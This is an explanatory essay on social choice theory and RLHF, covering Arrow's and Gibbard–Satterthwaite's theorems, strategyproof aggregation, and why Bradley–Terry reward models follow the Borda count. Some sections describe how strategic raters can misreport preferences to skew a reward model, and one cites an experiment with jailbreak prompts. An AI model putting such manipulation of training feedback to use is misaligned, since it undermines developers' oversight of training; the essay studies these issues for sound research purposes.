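This link is probably the best argument for independence in voting. As the political scientist Iain McLean put it, "Take out [independence] and you have gross manipulability." But the theorem shows only that some profile allows manipulation, not how often such profiles occur or whether raters know enough about one another's rankings to exploit them.

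### Where honesty is safe

With two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. When preferences are single-peaked, taking the median is also strategyproof. Suppose three raters want answers of 50, 100 and 300 words, and each likes an answer less the further its length is from their ideal. The median is 100 words. The rater who wants 300 words gains nothing by asking for 1,000, since the median stays at 100, and asking for fewer than 100 would only make the answer shorter. If the rule used the average, asking for 1,000 would raise the length from 150 words to about 383, which is closer to the 300 they want.

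Another escape is to use chance. Under *random dictatorship*, the rule draws one rater at random and picks that rater's favourite. Raters never gain by lying, because a ballot matters only if its rater is drawn, and the rule then picks whichever option that rater named as their favourite. Despite the rule's name, every rater has an equal chance of deciding the outcome if the draw is fair.

Gibbard showed in 1977 that any strategyproof rule that uses rankings and chance is a lottery over two kinds of rule: those that depend on only one rater's ranking, and those that can choose between only two particular options. If there are at least three options and the rule must always pick an option that every rater ranks first, the only possible rules are random dictatorships.

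Random dictatorship is bad at finding compromises. Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to anyone else, while a shared second choice is worth 0.9 to everybody. Random dictatorship always picks someone's favourite, for an average value of 0.01 per rater, when the compromise would have given 0.9. Other rules that use chance can do better here. One is the *maximal lottery*, a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats on average in head-to-head votes, but it is not strategyproof.

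### Can raters gain by misreporting to a reward model?

RLHF raters do not submit full rankings, but they can still lie about their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the similarity between reward models and the Borda count can give raters a reason to lie. In the Borda example above, rater 1 could get the same result by claiming to prefer C and D to B whenever those comparisons came up.

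*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which responses have two features, such as friendliness and detail. Rater 1 cares only about friendliness, and rater 2 only about detail.

| | Friendliness | Detail | Total reward, honest | Total reward, rater 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
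| Response B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, a system that maximises their total reward chooses A, which gives each of them 0.5. If rater 1 pretends to dislike detail as much as they like friendliness, the system chooses B. Rater 1 then gets 0.75 and rater 2 gets nothing.

The damage can be much worse than this, as Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can destroy nearly all the achievable welfare. The rater can pretend to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and so promote a response that has a lot of that feature but is almost worthless to everyone. The paper's examples concern two published methods that estimate a separate reward function for each rater or group before combining them. Ordinary RLHF pools all the labels, so these examples do not directly apply to it.

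They also prove that, with k raters, no strategyproof method (one that prevents all manipulation) can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average welfare. With 100 raters, the guarantee is at most 1%. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If one rater always gets their way, the result may be worthless to all the others. For methods that use chance, the proof relies on a case like the compromise example above, in which the raters share a second choice worth almost as much to each of them as their favourite. Both cases are extreme, and the loss may be much smaller with real raters' preferences.

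### Taking the median of separate models

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around their own bound by adding assumptions. Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and each rater's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model. It must also be possible to raise or lower the average level of each feature without affecting the others. Their learner then works in four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each rater's comparisons.
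2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each rater, given the limited data.
3. Take the median across raters, one feature at a time.
4. Choose the policy that does best in the worst case, over all the medians consistent with the plausible weights.

If the learner knew everyone's reported weights exactly, no rater could gain by lying. The best policy would push each feature as high as possible if its median weight were positive, and as low as possible if it were negative. For an odd number of raters with no zero weights, this is a majority vote on the direction of each feature, and majority voting between two options is strategyproof.

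In practice the learner must estimate the weights from noisy choices, so a small incentive to lie remains. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. If the raters are honest, the gap between the learner's average welfare and the best achievable is at most about

c₁ × √(d/k) + c₂ × k × √(d/n)

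where k is the number of raters, c₁ is a constant, and c₂ depends on how well the comparisons cover the behaviour of the best policy. The part with √(d/k) is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and the part with √(d/n) comes from estimating the weights. Ten times as many raters would need 100 times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the estimation part of the bound the same.

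The bound also depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that a policy can adjust each feature separately, which is difficult for detail and length because more detailed answers are usually longer. It also assumes that the median weight is close to the average weight, which may not be true when a minority cares much more than the majority. If 60 raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40 give it +10, the average is 3.4 but the median is −1. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not close this gap.

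### Building random dictatorship into one model

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies the aggregation step alone, assuming that the system already has each rater's reported feature weights. As in the median method, rewards are weighted sums of features. For each query, the model chooses between two responses, and a rater's welfare is the average reward they get from the model's choices, compared with choosing at random.

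In this setting, random dictatorship is strategyproof, and it yields the best choice when all raters have the same preferences. The obvious implementation is to train a model for each rater and draw one at random for each query. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can usually give every rater the same expected welfare as this lottery, and can otherwise come arbitrarily close. A single model can do this because its responses are partly random, so it can sometimes give the response one rater prefers and sometimes the response another prefers.

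Like random dictatorship, deciding each query by majority vote is strategyproof here, because each vote has two options and a rater's welfare is a weighted sum over queries. This does not contradict Gibbard's 1977 theorem, because the theorem assumes that raters may have any preferences over the possible outcomes.

In the worst case, random dictatorship can lose an unlimited amount of welfare. This happens when a few people care strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. Real preferences looked less extreme when Wojtowicz and colleagues studied people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people, some raters still did worse under random dictatorship than if the model had chosen at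 random, and the same was true under ordinary RLHF and when maximising total welfare.

They also find that ordinary pooled RLHF gives every rater the same welfare as random dictatorship, and so is strategyproof, under three conditions. Raters must always choose the response they prefer, each rater must supply the same share of the labels on every query, and training and deployment must use the same mix of queries.

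If raters' choices are noisy, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, a rater can gain by exaggerating. A rater whose reward for A is 1 higher than for B would honestly choose A 73% of the time, but can pull the model further towards A by choosing it every time. This is only mildly dishonest, since the rater is still naming the response they prefer. If every rater did this, the result would be random dictatorship, and nobody could gain by exaggerating further.

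This reassuring result depends on the model reproducing the division among raters. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, the model should choose A about 70% of the time. But the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF pushes the policy towards whichever response has the highest reward. A policy that always gives the highest-reward response picks a winner without using chance, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again if raters can have any rankings and three or more responses can win.

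### Charging raters for their influence

Economists also encourage honesty by charging people for the effect they have on others. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to raters who assign probabilities to answers instead of choosing one.

They first show how such a rater could cheat. One rater gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while all the others give them 0.2 and 0.8. The system takes the lowest probability that anyone gave each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If everyone reports honestly, the system produces 1/3 and 2/3. But if the first rater reports 13/15 and 2/15, the system produces the 0.6 and 0.4 that rater wanted.

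Their solution adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which economists developed for auctions and public projects. The system chooses the probabilities with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports, then charges each rater the amount by which their participation makes the others worse off. A simpler case shows why this works. Suppose answer A is worth $10 to one rater, and answer B is worth $3 to each of two others. A wins because $10 is more than $6, and the first rater pays the $6 that the others lose. If A were worth only $5 to the first rater, they could still make it win by claiming $10, but they would pay $6 for something worth $5.

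Park and colleagues prove that honesty is then every rater's best strategy, whatever the others report, and that the system maximises total welfare, measured by closeness to raters' true opinions. The proof assumes that raters care only about this closeness and the charge, and trade one against the other at a fixed rate. Someone must also have the power to charge raters, and Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency could tax them or AI companies could adjust their pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment schemes are often impractical, and designed their median method to avoid them. Park and colleagues tested reward models for summarising Reddit posts, but did not test the charges on real raters.

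### How much does manipulation matter?

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, argue that strategyproofness is less pressing when there are very many options and the outcome is a scoring function instead of a single winner. An election has a few candidates whom every voter can rank, while a reward model must score a vast range of responses, most of which no rater has seen. They suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems than deliberate manipulation by raters.

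Their argument is convincing for a rater who wants to promote one particular response, since the rater may never see that response and cannot easily predict how a few false labels would affect its score. It is weaker for a rater who wants to promote a general quality, such as a political slant. Reward models apply what they learn from rated responses to new ones with similar features, so a rater who always favours the same slant could affect responses that nobody has rated, even when the number of possible responses is very large.

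The results above show what a rater could gain by answering strategically, often assuming full knowledge of the other raters' preferences, but not how many raters actually do so. Paid raters may have little stake in how a model behaves and good reason to finish quickly. The evidence that unreliable answers matter is better. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A strategyproof method would not correct these errors, because it removes only the incentive to lie.

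## Does the theorem apply to training a model on many raters' preferences?

The argument that Arrow's theorem limits AI alignment is older than chatbots trained by RLHF. It began with *coherent extrapolated volition*, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. In his proposal, a powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and act on that. If people still disagreed after this reflection, the AI would have to combine their preferences.

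### The argument about humanity's values

*Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post by lukeprog (2011) on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists conditions for combining these preferences that are close to Arrow's. Its version of independence requires that adding a new option not change the group's preference between the old ones, which is the common confusion described earlier. lukeprog thought the AI could escape the theorem by using how strongly people want things, not only how they rank them. Neuroscience suggested that brains encode this strength, measured in nerve impulses per second.

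The commenter Wei Dai replied that economists already represent each person's preferences with numbers, but the scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all of someone's numbers by ten doesn't change the preferences they represent. The hard part is choosing scales for different people, and Dai thought it "morally indefensible" to use whatever scale a brain happens to use. Another commenter noted that people could rewire themselves to have numbers 100 times larger, and so gain more say.

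An anonymous post on the same forum, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), argued that strengths of preference would not help anyway. It cited a 1977 theorem by the economists Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler, which extends Arrow's result to preferences measured on arbitrary scales. The post suggested that an AI could avoid this theorem only by giving up the continuity assumption in standard models of individual preference. This seems to misread the theorem. A commenter called Nisan replied that continuity is a property of the combining procedure, so it does not restrict how the AI models each person.

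The theorem also requires that dropping an option not reorder the rest. Suppose the AI gives each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, then adds up the numbers. Two people value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while a third values B at 1, A at 0.5 and C at 0. B leads A by 2.8 to 2.5. If C is dropped, the AI rescales everyone's numbers so that each person's favorite of A and B gets 1 and the other gets 0, and A leads B by 2 to 1.

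Yudkowsky asked in the replies why anyone should care about such a failure, and argued that morally sensible procedures often violate conditions of this kind. One commenter answered that human values are fragile and an imperfect procedure would "shatter" them. Arrow's theorem does not support this claim. As another commenter pointed out, a procedure can violate Arrow's conditions without causing a catastrophe.

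### Mishra's argument about RLHF

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to RLHF. The raters are the voters, the model's outputs are the candidates, and the developer needs a rule to combine the raters' rankings. Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule for training models by RLHF while treating every rater equally, and from Sen's theorem that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

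Treating raters as voters and responses as candidates is reasonable when raters compare three or more responses to the same prompt. Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions, but he did not prove how many acceptable rules remain when one condition is relaxed, so it does not follow that only one remains. Equal treatment of raters does not cause the impossibility either, since pairwise majority and the Borda count both treat all raters alike.

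In a footnote, Mishra replaces non-dictatorship with the stronger requirement that all raters have the same weight. The impossibility still holds, because a rule that gives several raters equal weight has no dictator. But it rules out only the combination of equal weight with the other four conditions.

Reasonable voting rules can produce different winners from the same rankings. In one of Mishra's examples, 30% of raters rank three outputs A, B, C, 45% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. B wins under plurality with 45% of first places, while A wins under instant runoff with 55% after C is eliminated. (Mishra's text reverses the two results.) This difference is a good reason for developers to publish their voting rule, as Mishra recommends, but it doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem.

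The illustration of Sen's theorem does not work as written. It has three outputs: a political party is fascist, it is not fascist, or its agenda is too complicated for either label.

| Rater | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| A | complicated, fascist, not fascist |
| B | not fascist, complicated, fascist |

Sen's theorem requires two people who each decide one private matter, but Mishra lets rater B settle both "complicated" against "fascist" and "not fascist" against "complicated". The result is B's own ranking, which also respects the only preference the two raters share, "complicated" over "fascist", so there is no contradiction.

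The theorem is sound, but it is not obvious what counts as a private matter in RLHF. If a chatbot gives everyone the same answer about a party, that answer isn't private to any rater. Mishra's example of a student who does not want to encounter racist language is a better case. If the system can answer each user differently, an option is a complete list of who gets which answer, and each user could decide their own part of it. If people care only about their own answers, this gives everyone their favourite. The conflict with unanimity arises when people also care what others are told, as the prude and the libertine did.

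Mishra's claim that any model trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect is too strong. Sen's theorem shows that no rule can meet its conditions for every possible set of preferences, which does not imply that a model will be misaligned with every user given the preferences people actually have.

### How a reward model differs from an election

Dai and Fleisig reply that results about voting need adjusting before they apply to RLHF, because the two settings differ in several ways. They consider it naive to conclude from Arrow's theorem that democracy with direct public input is untenable.

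Arrow's theorem applies whenever there are at least three options, so having to score an unlimited range of responses instead of a few candidates doesn't exempt a reward model. Dai and Fleisig model each rater's reward as a weighted sum of a response's features. Even with two features, this structure doesn't rule out the combinations of rankings that make the theorem's conditions conflict. Suppose one response is only friendly, one is only detailed and one is neither. A rater with weights w₁ and w₂ gives them rewards of w₁, w₂ and 0, and suitable weights put these in any order. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to these three responses.

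*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) points out that the list of options also depends on the reward model. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and must give the same score to two responses with the same representation. In the earlier cycle, two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If A and C have the same representation, only two distinct options remain, and two options cannot form a cycle. But the model then predicts an even split between A and C, when two thirds of raters prefer C.

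Dong and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff, in which a richer representation loses less information but exposes more cycles. In this example, hiding the cycle has no benefit, because the best fit gives all three responses the same score whether or not the cycle is hidden. In general, a richer representation can reproduce any scores that a coarser one allows, so in principle its best fit is never worse.

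Another difference is that raters are only a sample of the people a model affects, and often an unrepresentative one. Mishra reports that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when developers pool labels from such a group, the trained model follows an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. This problem is serious but separate from the one Arrow's theorem addresses, because even a perfectly representative sample of raters would disagree, and someone would still have to combine their preferences.

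Finally, a reward model outputs scores, and it must score even responses that no rater has seen. The scores still imply a ranking, so Arrow's theorem applies to it. Dai and Fleisig restate unanimity for this setting. If everyone in the population values one response above another by more than some margin, its score should be higher by more than that margin. This condition is stronger than Arrow's because it covers people and responses for which there are no data.

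They also restate the requirement that a Condorcet winner should win, but in terms of the average strength of preference, which can contradict the majority. If 60 raters slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B, the average may favour B.

Dai and Fleisig are right that reward modelling involves two problems, combining preferences and generalising from them, and that RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on generalising. But a system that has to generalise still faces Arrow's problem when it combines preferences.

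### Why having less data does not help

Arrow's theorem assumes full rankings, but it still applies when each rater compares only a few pairs. Suppose a training method needed only those few comparisons and met all five of Arrow's conditions. We could then apply it to any set of full rankings by deciding in advance which pairs each rater will compare, reading those answers off the rankings, and giving the method nothing else. This procedure turns full rankings into a collective ranking, so by Arrow's theorem it must fail at least one condition, which contradicts the assumption that the method meets all five.

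Missing comparisons can cause new failures. If nobody compares A with B, the method may rank B above A even though every rater prefers A.

*Representative Social Choice* proves a similar result for random samples. Its procedures see randomly chosen people's rankings of the possible answers to randomly chosen questions. When questions have at least three answers and any collective ranking is allowed, no procedure can do all of the following with near certainty as the sample grows:

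- respect unanimous preferences;
- order two answers the same way for any two populations that divide in the same way between them;
- settle on one order of two answers whenever the population is not evenly divided.

Non-dictatorship isn't on the list because these procedures treat people as interchangeable, so they cannot have a dictator.

The paper also shows that majority voting works well when every question has only two answers, and gives pairwise labels as an example. This does not avoid Arrow's theorem if the result must be a ranking, because the comparisons of A with B, B with C and A with C are then not separate questions. Choosing the ranking that agrees with the most labels is a voting rule known as Kemeny's rule, which violates independence.

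Limits on what a model can learn may prevent the impossibility from applying. Roughly, it still applies if there are three answers A, B and C for which training could always move A above B without changing anything else, and could do the same for B above C and C above A. A model with strong enough built-in tendencies might not allow this, but then raters could not change some comparisons without changing others.

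### Arrow's conditions in a reward-model pipeline

An ordinary pipeline, in which developers pool raters' labels and fit one reward model, does as follows:

- *Unrestricted domain*: it meets this condition, since training accepts any set of labels. It even accepts labels from raters who contradict themselves, which Arrow's setting excludes. Fitting also produces scores when raters do not choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.
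- *Social ordering*: it meets this condition, because each response gets a single number.
- *Unanimity*: it meets this condition if every response can have its own score and raters compare every pair. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that a fitted model can then contradict a unanimous preference. Unseen responses need a restated condition like Dai and Fleisig's.
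- *Non-dictatorship*: it normally meets this condition, because no rater's preferences prevail on every pair whatever the others think. Equal treatment is less certain. Raters who supply more labels have more influence, and a prompt may have labels from only one rater.
- *Independence*: it fails this condition, though the condition needs careful restating first.

Arrow's independence condition concerns what raters prefer, not which labels they supply. A reward model can therefore use comparisons of other responses as evidence of how raters would order A and B, and if it predicts this correctly, it does not violate the condition. If the condition applied to labels instead, the order of A and B could depend only on labels that compare A with B. No reward model could then meet the condition and still score new responses, since it has to learn from comparisons of other responses.

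Even with complete data, which would leave nothing to predict, the fitted ranking would match the Borda count's under idealised conditions. Raters' opinions of C could therefore still reverse the order of A and B, so the violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives is not just a side effect of generalising.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite violating almost all the standard conditions of social choice theory. They show that it respects majority preferences under assumptions they consider mild.

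### Choosing a rule openly

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, take the theorem as guidance for design. To combine rankings without dictators, oligarchies or vetoes, they argue, developers must weaken independence. That leaves many rules to choose from, and the choice matters. Their example has 23 voters:

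| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count puts C first, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, and then A beats B by 12 to 11. The majority preferences form a cycle. A rule called *ranked pairs* breaks it by ignoring the narrowest victory, A's over B, which puts B first.

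In ordinary RLHF, the loss function determines how raters' preferences are combined, often without anyone discussing it. Conitzer and colleagues propose choosing the rule explicitly. In one version, several raters rank the same responses, a rule chosen in advance combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the collective ranking. In another, developers train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, use it to simulate a representative population, and combine the simulated ratings.

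Arrow's theorem still applies to both versions if they combine rankings, so any rule the developers choose will fail at least one of the theorem's conditions. But the developers can decide which failure to accept, and outsiders can see and dispute that decision. The first version has the drawback of needing several raters for each set of responses instead of one.

The right conditions may also depend on the task. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers might reasonably give experienced raters more weight, which would be objectionable in an election. They also suggest that the "voters" could be ethical principles, each used to rank a model's responses. Arrow's theorem still applies, but a dictator is less worrying when the voters are principles. Some developers would want to always follow a safety principle first and consult the others only to break ties, a rule that meets all of Arrow's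 conditions except non-dictatorship.

The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues treats alignment as a series of design choices and does not rely on Arrow's theorem. Developers collect judgements, combine them, extend the result to new responses, prompts and people, and then train a policy on it. The survey examines what particular methods do at each stage and how much welfare they can lose. This is more useful to a developer than a general impossibility result because it identifies which stage to change.

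Arguments that consider only the reward model are incomplete, because a condition that holds for the rewards can fail for the policy. Suppose every rater prefers A to B, and A's reward is higher by 2. If the starting model gives A 1% of the time and B 50% of the time, and β is 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of A against B by e², or about 7.4, but B is still almost seven times as likely as A.

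## What voting rule does a reward model follow, and which of Arrow's conditions does it break?

With enough data and the ability to give each response any score, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda counts. It therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it can fail to rank a response first even when most raters do.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

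The proof assumes that the developer knows what share of raters prefers one response to the other in every pair, that every pair counts equally, and that the model can give each response any score. The last assumption matters because rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features cannot always reproduce the Borda ranking, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* notes.

Write p(x, y) for the share of raters who prefer x to y. The logistic loss is then

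loss = −Σ p(x, y) × log σ(r(x) − r(y))

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different responses. Each pair therefore contributes one term for the raters who prefer x and another for those who prefer y.

When the loss is at its minimum, its derivative with respect to each reward is zero. For a single pair, the derivative with respect to r(x) is σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x, y), which is the share of raters the model predicts will prefer x minus the share who actually do. Adding this up over all the other responses y and setting the total to zero gives

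Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ p(x, y)

The right side is x's Borda count divided by the number of raters, since each rater gives x one point for every response they rank below it. The left side is the value the model predicts for the same quantity. The model can be wrong about individual pairs, but its errors across all the pairs that include a given response sum to zero.

Let F(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over all responses y, including x itself. The term for x is σ(0), or ½, so F(r(x)) equals x's Borda count per rater plus ½. F is the same strictly increasing function for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

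Developers often add a penalty on large rewards, (λ/2) × Σ r(x)², to keep the scores finite. This adds λ × r(x) to the left side of the equation. Because this term also rises with the reward, the order stays the same. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the result with this penalty included.

### From chess tournaments to chatbots

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. They all assumed that the Bradley–Terry model generated the results, so each player had a single underlying strength. In 2009 Lowell Bruce Anderson and three colleagues compared Zermelo's method with Borda voting and stated the result in nearly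 the form above.

Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF and emphasised what it means when raters disagree. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following. The proof holds for any shares p(x, y), whatever produced them, so fitting one reward combines the hidden contexts by the Borda count.

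They tested the effect of mixed instructions using a dataset from Anthropic, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The instruction could partly be inferred from the prompt, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. They then gave the reward models 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response.

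| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling produced a compromise between the two instructions that nobody had chosen. This experiment does not test whether the compromise is the Borda count, because a large language model is far from meeting the idealised conditions of the proof. In a separate simulation with a one-dimensional set of options, the learned rewards closely matched the Borda count.

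### Five raters and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the Borda count overrules a majority. Five people rank the colours red (R), blue (B) and green (G). The second profile below differs from the first only in where two of them rank green.

| Number of raters | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
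| 3 | B, R, G | B, R, G |
| 2 | R, G, B | R, B, G |

In the first profile, three of the five raters rank B first, so B beats both R and G by three to two and is the Condorcet winner. But R has 7 Borda points, B has 6 and G has 2. With G's reward set to 0, the best fit gives R about 1.55 and B about 1.24. The model predicts that 58% of raters prefer R to B, but only 40% do.

In the second profile, B has 8 points, R has 7 and G has none, so the reward model ranks B above R. The only change from the first profile is that two raters moved G from above B to below it. Every rater orders R and B as before, but their collective order has reversed, which violates independence.

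G now loses every comparison, so lowering its reward always improves the fit, and without a penalty the reward falls without limit. The gap between the rewards for B and R settles at log(3/2), about 0.41, which matches the 60% of raters who prefer B to R.

Reinforcement learning can magnify these small gaps, because it multiplies the odds of one response against another by e^(gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is 0.1, the first profile makes R more than 20 times as likely relative to B as it was before training, and the second makes B more than 50 times as likely relative to R.

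R is a reasonable compromise in the first profile, because every rater puts it first or second, while two of the five put B last. Maura-Rivero and colleagues nevertheless find R's victory counterintuitive, and propose choosing responses by maximal lottery instead. Halpern and colleagues describe favouring broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones as the characteristic strength of the Borda count. The usual criticism is that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Neither view is obviously right for a chatbot, since a bland answer may be best for a question about a disputed election but probably not for a poem.

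### Rewards depend on which responses the developer samples

In real datasets, some pairs appear more often than others, because a language model usually generates the responses and produces some kinds of answer more often. If the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, the proof still works, except that each response's rank depends on how often it would beat a response drawn from that distribution, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

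This can change the result even if every rater's ranking stays the same. In the first colour profile, 40% of raters prefer R to B, all of them prefer R to G, and 60% prefer B to each of the others. If G makes up a share g of the sampled responses, R's average win rate minus B's is 0.5g − 0.1. R therefore ranks above B if G makes up more than 20% of the sample, and below B if it makes up less.

The collective ranking depends on how the developer chose to sample the responses, perhaps without noticing that this was a choice. This does not violate Arrow's independence condition, because there is only one profile. Strictly speaking, the training procedure becomes an aggregation rule only once someone fixes how to sample the responses.

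This is most likely to happen with near-duplicates, because a language model often produces the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose the sample contains one R, one G and four copies of B, and raters split evenly between the copies. G is now a sixth of the sample, so B overtakes R. Copying a response can also hurt it. Four copies of R, with one B and one G, would also put B ahead, because R gains most from comparisons with G, and these would be rarer.

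Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study this problem in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They represent each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. A training method is *robust to approximate clones* if adding a response close enough to an existing one barely changes the existing rewards and gives the new response almost the same reward as its neighbour. They prove that standard reward modelling is not robust in this sense, even when the data show the raters' preferences exactly.

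Their remedy is to give each response a weight equal to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. In the loss, they multiply each comparison by the weights of both responses. They illustrate the weights with a square that has responses at three of its corners:

| Response | Weight before | Weight after adding a near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
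| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-duplicate | – | 0.395 |

The two similar responses now have a total weight of 0.42, up from 0.375 for the original alone, and the other weights barely change. If the new response were even closer to the original, the difference would be smaller. Procaccia and colleagues prove that their weighted loss is robust to approximate clones, as long as each rater's reward changes gradually across the space.

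They also ran a small test with the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method gave the highest average reward to descriptions about romance with the original data, but to descriptions about art after the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted method gave roughly the same rewards both times. The test shows that the problem can occur outside a proof, but not how common it is. The researchers doubt that ordinary answers to this prompt would fall so neatly into three topics.

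The rule under the weighted loss is still a form of Borda count. It ranks responses by their weighted win rates, which amounts to comparing each one with opponents spread evenly over the space instead of with those the language model produced. It therefore still violates independence. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers must also decide when two responses count as close. This can be difficult, since adding the word "not" to a medical instruction barely changes the text but may reverse what raters think of it.

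### Training on majority labels gives Copeland's rule

Replacing several raters' labels with the majority label changes the voting rule. Each share p(x, y) becomes 1 if most raters prefer x and 0 if most prefer y, so the right side of the equation becomes the number of head-to-head majority votes that x wins. The rest of the proof is the same, so the reward model ranks responses by their number of wins. With an odd number of raters and no ties, this is Copeland's rule.

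In both colour profiles, B wins two majority votes, R wins one and G wins none, so B comes first. In the earlier example with 21 raters and four options, pooling all the labels would put B first, as the Borda count does, while majority labels would put the Condorcet winner C first. Xiao and colleagues call the majority-label method Copeland RLHF. They prove that, with complete rankings, it respects unanimous preferences and always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

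A Condorcet winner wins every comparison in the majority labels, so its reward would grow without limit unless training penalizes large rewards or stops early. A more serious problem is that a 51 to 49 vote has the same effect as a 100 to 0 vote, so a few raters can decide the result when the vote is close.

### Does one label per pair restore majority rule?

Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF respects majorities more often than the Borda result suggests. Their key assumption is that exactly one rater labels each pair of responses, though different raters may label different pairs. They consider this realistic because a second label would double the cost. In InstructGPT, for instance, a rater ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons.

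Under this assumption, every share p(x, y) is 0 or 1, so pooled labels and majority labels are the same. The Borda count and Copeland's rule then agree, and the reward model ranks a response first if it wins all its comparisons. If the labels form a cycle between A, B and C, all three get the same reward, even though the only rater who compared A with B preferred one of them.

The theorem is correct, but "majority" in it means the one rater who labelled the pair. It does not follow that the model respects the majority of the population, as the first colour profile shows. Suppose a separate, randomly chosen rater labels each of the three pairs. The label for R and G always favours R, and the other two depend on who is chosen:

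| Labels | Probability | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| R over B | 40% | R |
| B over R, and B over G | 36% | B |
| B over R, and G over B | 24% | Three-way tie |

B is the population's Condorcet winner, but R is more likely to come first. On average, R wins 1.4 comparisons, B wins 1.2 and G wins 0.4, which are their Borda counts divided by five. If one rater ranks all the responses to a prompt, as in InstructGPT, the reward model would reproduce that rater's ranking for that prompt, regardless of everyone else's preferences.

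A real reward model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so when many raters label similar responses to similar prompts, it has to fit their conflicting labels together. The effective shares are then no longer 0 or 1. Having only one label per pair therefore does little to explain why RLHF works well in practice. A simpler explanation is that raters agree on many comparisons, and when they largely agree, the Borda count and majority rule usually give the same answer.

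### Building a loss for a chosen voting rule

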